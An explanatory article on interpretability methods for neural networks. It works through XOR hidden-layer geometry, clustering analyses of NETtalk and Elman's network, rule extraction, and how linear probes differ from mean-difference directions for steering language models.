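# Reading learned features from the geometry of hidden activations in neural networks

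## What does it mean to read a feature from hidden activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units. Training adjusts the numbers inside the units until the network's outputs match the desired ones. The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but the learning algorithm, not a person, determines what the units in between respond to. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) explain in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the layers in between are called "hidden" because the training data contain no target values for them.

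Reading a feature from hidden activations means using the numbers a network computes between its input and output to infer which properties of the input it has learned to represent. A network that sorts photographs of animals might compute a quantity that rises when fur is visible, even if no training label mentioned fur. Researchers have been reading features this way for nearly as long as they have trained networks with hidden layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among the early steps Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over several units and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of the path a small network's hidden state follows as it processes a sentence word by word.

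### Units, layers and outputs

Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the simplest such function and perhaps the most common. ReLU(s) = max(s, 0) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Without the nonlinear function, several layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

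A layer's activation space has one axis for each hidden unit. Each input to the network becomes a point in this space, whose coordinates are the activations that the input produces. A layer with thousands of units has a space that nobody can draw, but distances work the same way there as in the plane of a two-unit layer. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates.

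In a plain feedforward network, each layer passes its activations only to the next, so the point is all that the later layers receive about an input. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes each layer as a bottleneck for this reason. This is also why the geometry of a single layer is worth studying.

The output layer turns the last hidden point into an answer. When there are several possible answers, it computes a score for each, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each score z by the sum of exp(z) over all the scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with six scores, the two highest are 3.2 and 1.2, and the top answer gets a probability of 0.74. A yes-or-no question needs only one logit z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) gives the probability of "yes", which is 0.5 when z is 0.

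The network's confidence is the probability that its output layer gives to the top answer. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest-scoring answers tie. Logits are linear in the activations of the last hidden layer, so the boundary between two answers is flat in that layer's space. It is a straight line if the layer has two units and a plane if it has three.

### Four inputs, three hidden points

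XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit cannot compute it, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and the two that return 1 sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

Two hidden ReLU units are enough to get round this. The network here uses the hidden layer that Goodfellow and colleagues constructed by hand, followed by a sigmoid output so that the answers come out as probabilities:

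- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- z = 10(h1 − 2h2 − 0.5)

Take the input (1, 1). The sum x1 + x2 is 2, so h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The logit is 10(2 − 2 − 0.5) = −5, and the sigmoid of −5 is about 0.007, a firm "no". The other inputs go the same way:

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden point (h1, h2) | Logit z | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
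| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | −5 | 0.007 | 0 |

The line h1 − 2h2 = 0.5 now separates the answers in the hidden plane. The point (1, 0) lies on one side, and (0, 0) and (2, 1) lie on the other. All three points are about 0.22 from the line, so the confidence is 0.993 for each of the four inputs, though it varies elsewhere in the plane.

Both units depend only on the sum x1 + x2, which places the inputs on a line at 0, 1, 1 and 2, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) merge before any nonlinearity is applied. ReLU then bends the line at its middle point, so that a straight cut can isolate that point. In larger networks, one should mostly expect inputs to lie close together and only rarely to merge exactly like this. Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, proved that a layer with as many units as inputs, an invertible weight matrix and a smooth function such as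 tanh can stretch and squeeze the space but can never merge two different points.

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share one of the three points, so nothing after the hidden layer can distinguish them. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have their own point, and h1 equals the number of inputs that are on. The hidden layer therefore represents how many inputs are on, but not which ones. In a network this small, one could learn the same thing from the weights. That is much harder with millions of weights, but the positions of the points are still easy to compute.

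Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, and 296 of them reached near-zero error. Of these, 156 merge the two inputs that have one unit on, as the network above does. The other 140 merge (0, 0) with (1, 1) and keep (0, 1) and (1, 0) apart, so they represent which input is on but cannot distinguish none from both. All 296 give the correct answer for all four inputs, so the outputs alone do not show which pair a network merges.

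Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not normally find a solution as clean as their hand-built one. They were right that it would not normally produce whole-number values. But once Theiss and colleagues allowed for differences of scale, the trained networks fell into six types. One type, with 34 networks, is the hand-built solution with its inputs recoded as −1 and +1.

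### Clusters of inputs, directions, and groups of units

The activations of the XOR network also fit in a small matrix, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can compare the columns or the rows, and the results mean different things. Similar columns form an activation cluster, a group of inputs whose points lie close together and apart from the rest. The columns for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical, so those two inputs form a cluster. Similar rows form a unit group, a set of hidden units that respond to the same inputs. The rows for h1 and h2 have a correlation of 0.82, so a method that groups units by similarity might well put them together. Yet the output adds h1 and subtracts twice h2, so the two units have opposite effects on it. The word "cluster" can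 mean a set of inputs or a set of units, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

A reader may also look for directions in activation space along which the inputs vary. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and an input's position along it is a single number. Along the h1 axis, the four inputs sit at 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the count of inputs that are on. Along the combination h1 − 2h2, they sit at 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR, an output that neither unit gives alone. Bau contrasts the hypothesis that networks store each concept in a single unit with the hypothesis that they store concepts as patterns over many units, each of which takes part in many concepts. He notes that some individual units seem to match a recognisable concept but many have no clear meaning of their own, which is a good reason to look at directions as well as individual units.

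For clusters of inputs, a common first tool is k-means. It describes each cluster by its centroid, the mean of the points in it, and the user has to choose the number of clusters, k, beforehand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick k starting centroids, for example k of the points at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
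4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

No round can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centroids, so the procedure converges, though the result can depend on how it was initialized.

With k = 3 and a starting centroid on each of the three hidden points, k-means returns the three XOR clusters immediately. With k = 2, it can never settle on one cluster for each XOR answer. If the centroids start at (1, 0) and (2, 1), k-means groups the input (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1) alone. If they start at (0, 0) and (1, 0), it leaves the input (0, 0) alone instead. Grouping the inputs by answer would put the centroid for answer 0 at (1, 0.5) and the centroid for answer 1 at (1, 0). The hidden point (0, 0) has answer 0 but is nearer to (1, 0), so step 2 would move it to the cluster for answer 1.

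The network separates the answers perfectly with a line, but a method based on distance to two centroids misses the separation. Raising k to three fixes the problem here only because we already know that three is right. Adding clusters can always reduce the total squared distance, which reaches zero when every distinct point has its own cluster, so the fit alone does not give the right number of clusters.

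### Present in the geometry, or used by the network

Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the XOR network, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with an outgoing weight of zero. The input (1, 0) now maps to (1, 0, 1) and the input (0, 1) maps to (1, 0, 0), so there are four hidden points instead of three. Anyone who studies these points will correctly conclude that the layer records which input is on. But h3 has no effect on the output, which is the same as before for every possible input.

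A property therefore counts as a feature of the network only if it passes two tests. First, it must be present in the geometry, so that one can recover it from where the activations lie. Second, the network must use it, so that the output changes when one changes the activation in a way that alters the property. Setting h3 to 0, 1 or 50 does not change the output. Setting h2 to 0 for the input (1, 1) raises the logit from −5 to 15 and flips the answer.

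Even the original two-unit network has a difference between hidden activations that doesn't affect its output. The hidden points for "none on" and "both on" are 2.24 apart, farther than any other pair. But h1 − 2h2 is 0 everywhere on the straight line between them, so moving an activation along that line doesn't change the output.

Theiss and colleagues proved a general version of this. By adding enough spare units to a ReLU network, one can bring the similarities between its activations for each pair of inputs as close as one likes to those of a different ReLU network on the same inputs, without changing the function the first network computes. They also found that, among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest weights have no such spare units. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR types meet, these smallest-weight networks share a single geometry. Training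 does not generally guarantee the smallest weights, so this is reassuring only for networks whose weights are close to the smallest possible.

The gap between encoding a property and using it also appears in networks where nobody has planted an idle unit. The usual test for whether a property is present is *probing*, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) applied this test to networks trained on synthetic tasks and found that they encode properties they don't need for the task, though networks with smaller hidden layers do so less. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), lists its correlational nature among the standing criticisms. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use directly. They removed a property such as part of speech from a language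 model's activations and checked whether its word predictions got worse. They concluded that high probing accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information to predict words.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran both tests where the right answer is known. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover the depth of nesting from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. A transformer uses attention links to bring information from one position to another. When they blocked only the link between the closing bracket and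 its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link.

However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities from which the model computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes. An intervention at one place can miss a use at another. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) gives a starker example from language models that learn a task from a few demonstrations in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet transplanting the activation at any single position transferred the task 0% of the time. Transplanting the activations at nearly all positions together did transfer it. If an intervention leaves the output unchanged, the network may ignore the property, or it may hold the same information in several places.

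An intervention can also mislead when it changes the output. Setting h2 to 0 for the input (1, 1) put the XOR network at the hidden point (2, 0), which no input produces, since h2 always equals h1 − 1 once h1 exceeds 1. The flipped answer shows that the output layer uses h2, but it is weaker evidence about what the network does on inputs it can receive. Replacing the activation for (1, 1) with the one for (0, 1) avoids this problem because both activations occur in normal operation. The count changes from two to one, and the output goes from 0.007 to 0.993.

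## What did clustering reveal in the first small networks, and what did it miss?

K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters in advance, which is awkward when the aim is to find out how many kinds of input a network distinguishes. Researchers who analysed hidden layers in the late 1980s often used hierarchical clustering instead. It builds a tree of nested clusters and leaves the choice of number until afterwards:

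1. Treat every point as a cluster of its own.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of clusters.
3. Merge the two closest clusters and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one cluster remains.

The points are the leaves of the tree, and each merge is a fork whose height is the distance between the clusters it joins. Cutting the tree at some height gives a set of clusters. Step 2 also needs a rule for the distance between clusters that contain several points. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) lists three common rules. Single linkage uses the distance between the two clusters' nearest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members, and the third rule averages the distances over all pairs.

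In the XOR network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden point, so they merge at height 0. The input (0, 0) joins next because it is at distance 1 from that pair, while (1, 1) is at distance 1.41. The input (1, 1) joins last, at a height of 1.41 under single linkage, 1.69 under average linkage and 2.24 under complete linkage. Under all three rules, cutting the tree into two clusters groups (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have the opposite answer.

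### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk converts English spelling into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. It takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, analysed a version with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the phonemes right on 1,000 common words. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter c pronounced as k, they averaged the hidden activations over the training words. They then clustered the 79 averages by Euclidean distance with complete linkage. (Their caption calls the result a clustering "of hidden units", but the leaves of the tree are kinds of input.)

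The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and nobody could match units across the networks, but the three trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details. I think this is still the best argument for studying activations rather than weights.

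The vowel/consonant split may simply reflect the training targets, though. NETtalk's output units stood for articulatory features, such as whether a sound is nasal or how high the tongue is, so the targets for vowels already differed systematically from those for consonants. Rosenberg removed this information by giving each phoneme its own output unit, which makes every pair of targets equally different. He averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes over 1,000 words outside the training set, and used one minus the correlation as the distance between phonemes. The split reappeared with two exceptions. The vowels now divided into those made at the front of the mouth and those made at the back, and then by tongue height.

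Neither the inputs nor the targets described the mouth, so Rosenberg looked for the source of this map in the dictionary. He counted how often each of ten vowels is spelled with each letter and found that similar vowels tend to have similar spellings. The vowels in "boot" and "book", for example, are both spelled mostly with o and u. Using only these counts, he could predict a vowel's place in the mouth with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.96 using the hidden activations. For tongue height, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.96. High correlations are easy to get with only ten vowels and three or four predictors, and the 0.79 was not statistically significant. Still, much of the apparent model of the mouth was a regularity of English spelling that the network had learned.

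The finer branches also depend on the analysis. In Rosenberg's clustering, consonants grouped by their usual letter and vowels by sound, the reverse of the earlier result. The two studies used different output codes, averages and distance measures, so it's unclear which difference caused the reversal. Rosenberg did find some agreement between the clusters and the network's mistakes. The mistakes mostly replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, and the network tended to confuse vowels that were close in articulation.

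### Nouns and verbs in Elman's network

Jeffrey Elman's network processed sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. It was recurrent, meaning that at each step it received the current word and a copy of its hidden activations from the previous step. For *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He coded each word as a string of 31 digits, all zeros except for a single 1 in a different position for each word. The codes were all equally different from one another, so the network could learn about word classes only from word order.

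After training, Elman ran the roughly 27,500 words of text through the network again and saved the activations of its 150 hidden units. He averaged them for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The main division was between verbs and nouns. The verbs split by whether they require an object, allow one or never take one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included a group of breakable things and a group of edible ones.

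The training data contained no labels for these classes. The classes emerged because words of the same class have similar successors, so representing them similarly helps a network predict the next word. Elman's network predicted well, with an average cosine of 0.916 between its outputs and the true next-word probabilities, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in direction.

Tony Plate raised an objection that Elman printed in a footnote. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same kinds of words as other nouns. Nouns could therefore have similar average activations across contexts even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering the activations for all the individual occurrences without averaging. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch. Within the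 "boy" branch, occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the "girl" branch was arranged similarly.

This check rules out an artefact of averaging, but it doesn't show how much of the structure came from training. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that recurrent networks with small random weights have meaningful activation clusters before any training. Those clusters correspond to recent input histories that are useful for prediction. In another experiment, Elman froze the trained network, replaced "man" throughout a new text with an invented word, "zog", and found that "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never received "zog" during training, so the word's position, too, must have come largely from its context. An untrained network would have been a useful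 comparison for the whole tree.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment with less clear results. The tree separated nouns from verbs poorly when they averaged activations by the current word, as Elman had, but much better when they averaged by the word the network was to predict. Their network was less accurate than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against about 0.05, which may explain some of the difference between their results and his.

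They then clustered the words without the network, using next-word probabilities computed directly from the text, and got a tree very similar to the one from the current-word averages. As with Rosenberg's spelling counts, this doesn't make the clusters spurious, since the network's task was to learn such statistics. But a sensible tree is weak evidence that the network learned anything more.

A stronger test needs a task whose correct internal states are known. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) provides one by comparing recurrent networks with finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states according to exact rules. In well-trained networks, the hidden activations for different states were separable, and standard clustering methods grouped activations from similar states. Clustering can evidently recover the right structure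 when a task consists of a few discrete states, but English spelling, with its rules and exceptions, is a harder case.

### The exception words

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tested the standard methods on a descendant of NETtalk. The network had 300 hidden units and learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words. It pronounced every training word correctly, including the irregular ones, and scored 98.8% on 166 new non-words. Any analysis that implied it mispronounced a training word was therefore wrong.

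Bullinaria first clustered the average activations for 65 letter-to-sound correspondences. The tree sensibly grouped vowels, consonants and silent letters, with a few oddities such as k among the silent letters. He then clustered 72 individual words containing the letter i, which is short in "hit" and long in "pint". The tree appeared to divide them into short and long, but it misplaced some words, putting "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". A whole sub-rule, for words ending in "-ind" such as "wind" and "kind", also fell on the wrong side.

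The cluster tree reflected the spelling rule that a final e lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, which the network had also learned.

The distances help to explain this. Among the 65 averages, the mean distance between points was 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and among the i words it was 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. When all points are about equally far apart, small differences in distance determine which ones merge first. Bullinaria concluded that clustering "doesn't make much sense" for such points, and the problem is more widespread in very wide layers. If two words differ by 3.9 in ways that don't affect the vowel, adding a perpendicular difference of 1 along the direction that determines the vowel raises their Euclidean distance only to about 4.03. The network's output can depend entirely on that added difference, even though it has little effect on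 the tree.

The exception words still fell in the wrong clusters when Bullinaria trained a network with only 30 hidden units, about as many as the task needed. This suggests that the surplus units in his 300-unit network didn't cause the problem. He had chosen 300 so that the network would degrade gradually when he damaged it.

### Looking for directions instead

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the tree with a small number of directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its component. Plotting the points along the first two components gives the two-dimensional projection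 that preserves the most variance.

In Bullinaria's network, the first three principal components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of the first two left out more than 82% of it. The plot separated vowels, consonants and silent letters when he used averages, but for individual words, "give" and the "-ind" words were still in the wrong place. The 30-unit network was only slightly better, with 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6% of the variance in its first three components.

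A plot can miss the direction a network uses even when it captures most of the variance. In the XOR network, the first principal component holds 93% of the variance and orders the four input patterns by how many inputs are on, so the two patterns with answer 1 land between the two with answer 0. The output layer uses the direction h1 − 2h2, which holds just 7%. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much the output depends on them.

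Bullinaria also tried multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat plot so that the order of their distances matches the original order as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. The exception words moved to the edges of their clusters but stayed on the wrong side, because the problem lay in the original distances.

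In discriminant analysis, the user labels each point by group, here short i or long i, and the method finds the direction that best separates the groups. The total variance along any direction, S, is the variance between the group means, B, plus the variance within the groups. The method maximizes B/S, which is 1 when all points in each group have the same value along that direction and 0 when the group means coincide.

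With 160 words, Bullinaria got a perfect B/S of 1.0000. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random and got 1.0000 again. This happened because a direction in this layer has 300 adjustable weights, and placing each of 160 points at one of two chosen values imposes only 160 conditions. Almost any labels would therefore have allowed a perfect separation, so he could learn nothing about the network from finding one.

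Using all 511 relevant training points helped, with B/S at 0.98 for the true labels and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction still failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly. With 14,766 generated words and non-words, B/S fell to 0.83 and the two groups overlapped heavily. Bullinaria then adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every point correctly. Even so, the words near its dividing line were mostly not the ones for which the network's output was borderline, and the same procedure could also separate randomly assigned groups, though not in the 30-unit network. Repeating an analysis with random labels is therefore an easy way to check whether a separating direction is meaningful.

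### Projecting onto the output weights

Bullinaria's remedy was to use the directions the network had already learned. The weights of a phoneme's output unit define a direction in activation space, and a word's position along it, minus a threshold, is the score for that phoneme before the final sigmoid. The 38 directions were nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean angle of 84°.

He plotted the i words with the short-i score on one axis and the long-i score on the other. The two groups now separated clearly, with the exceptions on the correct side, but this was guaranteed because the plot shows the network's own scores and the network got these words right. The positions within each group were more informative. The words nearest the border included exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind".

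B/S along the line between the two sounds was 0.72, lower than discriminant analysis had achieved. Training put little pressure on the network to make its groups compact, because once a score is far into the flat part of the sigmoid, further changes barely alter the output. Discriminant analysis found a direction that gave more compact groups, but it was the wrong direction, at 113° to the network's own. The step-by-step adjustment reduced the angle only to 63°. In the 30-unit network the corresponding angles were 24° and 3°, so the spare units caused most of the error.

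The plot also helped explain the errors the network made when Bullinaria damaged it by shrinking all its weights by a common factor. The points drifted in roughly the same direction across the plot, and those closest to a border crossed it first. The early errors were therefore mainly on uncommon exception words, which the network pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error. None of the distance-based pictures showed these words near the border between the sounds for the right reason.

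Projection onto the output weights, however, is straightforward only when the hidden layer feeds the output directly and each answer has its own output unit. It also can't directly reveal a category such as "vowel", because this network had an output unit for each phoneme but none for vowels as a group. One can combine the methods by projecting first and then clustering the 38-dimensional scores. Contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989, similarly multiplies each hidden activation by its outgoing weight before the search for structure, so that units with little influence on the output count for less.

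### Turning clusters into rules

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, used clustering more ambitiously, to replace a network with a short list of if-then rules. They clustered the activation values of one hidden unit at a time, so the method never has to compare distances across hundreds of axes. Each cluster is a set of inputs that give that unit similar values.

One of Lu and colleagues' test problems was to sort invented people into Group A or Group B using nine attributes, including salary, commission, age and the make of their car. The true rule depended only on age and salary. They trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 examples, coding the attributes as 86 binary inputs. They then pruned it, removing weak connections and retraining for as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. By their count, this cut the connections from 386 to 17 and left three hidden units.

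The extraction itself had four steps:

1. Group each hidden unit's activation values, and replace every value with the mean of its group. If the network's accuracy falls too far, use narrower groups. Here the three units needed three, two and three groups.
2. List every combination of groups, 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 in all, and compute the output for each. Five combinations gave Group A, and three rules covered them.
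3. For each group that appears in those rules, find the inputs that produce it. The second unit, for instance, was in its lower group when salary was below 100,000 and age was below 40.
4. Substitute the input conditions into the output rules, and discard any rule that no person could satisfy.

Four rules for Group A remained:

- Salary below 100,000, no commission, and age up to 40.
- Salary of at least 25,000, some commission, and age 60 or over.
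- Salary below 125,000, no commission, and age from 40 to 60.
- Salary from 50,000 to just under 100,000, and age below 40.

Everyone else belonged to Group B. In these data, people received no commission exactly when their salary was 75,000 or more, so the four rules are equivalent to the true one. The pruned network was 96.3% accurate on the training data, to which Lu and colleagues had added noise, and 100% accurate on the test data. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, scored 96.0% on the test data with 18 rules.

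The first step includes a check that the NETtalk and Elman trees lacked. It intervenes on the network by replacing activations with their group means. If the network stays accurate, the differences within each group matter little for the task. But the resulting rules are only as good as the network. On a harder problem, where the pruned network was 92.9% accurate on test data, two of the five extracted rules were always right on 10,000 new cases, while the worst was right 78.3% of the time.

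Pruning was essential because the method lists combinations. A hidden unit connected to all 86 inputs could receive up to 2^86 patterns, about 8 × 10^25. After pruning, the three units had four, two and five inputs, which allow at most 16, 4 and 32 patterns. The number of hidden units matters just as much, because with three groups per unit, a layer as wide as Bullinaria's would have 3^300 combinations, a number with 144 digits.

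Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, addressed hidden units that still had too many inputs after pruning. For each one, he trained a small network to predict which group the unit's activation would fall in, pruned that network, and repeated the process until every unit had few enough inputs. This produced reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems in molecular biology and signal processing. But the rules describe the pruned and retrained network, which may not compute its answers the same way as the original.

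## Which geometric readout matches what the network itself uses?

Most layers of a deep network feed other hidden layers, so Bullinaria's projection onto the output weights isn't available there. Instead, researchers usually fit a direction from labelled examples by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on one layer's activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. The probe scores an activation x by its dot product with a weight vector w, which measures how far x lies along w, and compares that score with a threshold.

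Linear probes date back to 2016 work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, and they have since succeeded on many kinds of network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that these successes did not explain why a linear boundary should work inside a nonlinear network. A probe's success also does not show that the later layers use the direction w.

### Four readouts for two classes

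Let m0 and m1 be the centroids of two classes, and let S be the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over both classes. The common readouts compute a direction from these in different ways.

- **Nearest centroid** assigns x to the class with the closer mean. Expanding the squared distances shows that this is the same as checking whether (m1 − m0)·(x − (m0 + m1)/2) is positive. It suits round clusters of equal width.
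- **Difference of means** uses the same direction, m1 − m0, but leaves the threshold free, so one class can be wider or more common than the other. It still ignores which way each cluster spreads.
- **The linear discriminant** uses w = S⁻¹(m1 − m0). It assumes that the clusters are ellipses with the same shape and tilt. If they are also Gaussian, no other score separates them better.
- **Logistic regression** sets the probability of class 1 to the sigmoid of w·x + b and picks the w and b that make the true labels most probable. It assumes nothing about cluster shape except that the log-odds of class 1 change linearly with x.

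With Gaussian clusters of the same shape and plenty of data, logistic regression finds the discriminant direction. When there are more units than examples, a plane can usually separate the classes in the training data perfectly, as Bullinaria found. Unpenalized logistic regression then moves towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the points nearest the gap.

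### A probe that is right about the class and wrong about the feature

Suppose a layer has two units. Class 0 is centred on (−1, 0) and class 1 on (1, 0), and both clusters are Gaussian with covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Turning an input from class 0 into class 1, with everything else unchanged, moves its activation by (2, 0). The inverse of the covariance matrix is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the discriminant is (5.56, −4.44), about 39 degrees away from the direction in which the feature moves the activations.

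The second unit has the same average in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The discriminant still gives it a large weight, because the two units rise and fall together within each class. When the second unit reads 1, the first is on average 0.8 higher than usual, for reasons unrelated to the class. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit removes this variation. The gap between the class means stays at 2, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36, and accuracy rises from 84% to 95%.

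We can use each direction to change the class of an input at (−1, 0). Adding the mean difference takes it to (1, 0), the centre of class 1. Moving it along (1, −0.8) far enough to raise the probe's score by the same amount takes it to about (0.22, −0.98). The probe gives both points the same score, but the second intervention moves the feature only 61% as far as the first and changes the second unit by nearly a standard deviation.

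How much this matters depends on the later layers. If they use only the first unit, intervening along the probe's direction gives 61% of the intended effect. If training has led them to cancel the nuisance variation as the probe does, they also use (1, −0.8). Both interventions then work equally well, and the one along the probe's direction changes the activations less. The positions of the activations are the same in both cases, so one has to intervene to tell them apart.

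A discriminant can still be converted into the feature's direction by multiplying it by the covariance matrix. The discriminant (1, −0.8) becomes (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) traces this relation to a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, which distinguished the filter that best detects a signal from the pattern that the signal produces.

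### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found this gap in Meta's Llama 2 language models, using simple statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The activations came from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

They fitted one direction by logistic regression and another by difference of means, using true and false statements about cities. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model labelled them true. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on that direction's own probe to the average true statement's score. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated the false statements just like true ones.

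In the model with 13 billion parameters, the logistic-regression direction had an effect of 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference. For turning true statements into false ones, the effects were 0.19 and 0.90. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain this in the same way as the two-unit example. They argue that some other feature varies along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, and that the logistic-regression direction tilts away from that feature.

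The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, and logistic regression was ahead (0.99 against 0.89) for turning true into false. Marks and Tegmark also computed the mean difference between non-factual texts with likely and unlikely endings. It classified truth poorly overall, but in the smaller model it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the intervention may have made them seem plausible rather than true. A large causal effect shows that a direction affects the output, but not which property it represents.

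Sadeghi and Becker replaced the choice between two directions with a continuous family, (S + λI)⁻¹(m1 − m0), where I is the identity matrix. The family runs from the discriminant at small λ to the mean difference at very large λ. In the two-unit example, λ = 1 halves the second weight and reduces the angle from 39 to 22 degrees. They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

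Classification was best when λ was close to the average variance per axis. A random example with the property then outscored a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times the average variance per axis, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

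The penalty varied a lot, though. For truthfulness, the direction at the probing peak had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for fitting and steering, that advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third.

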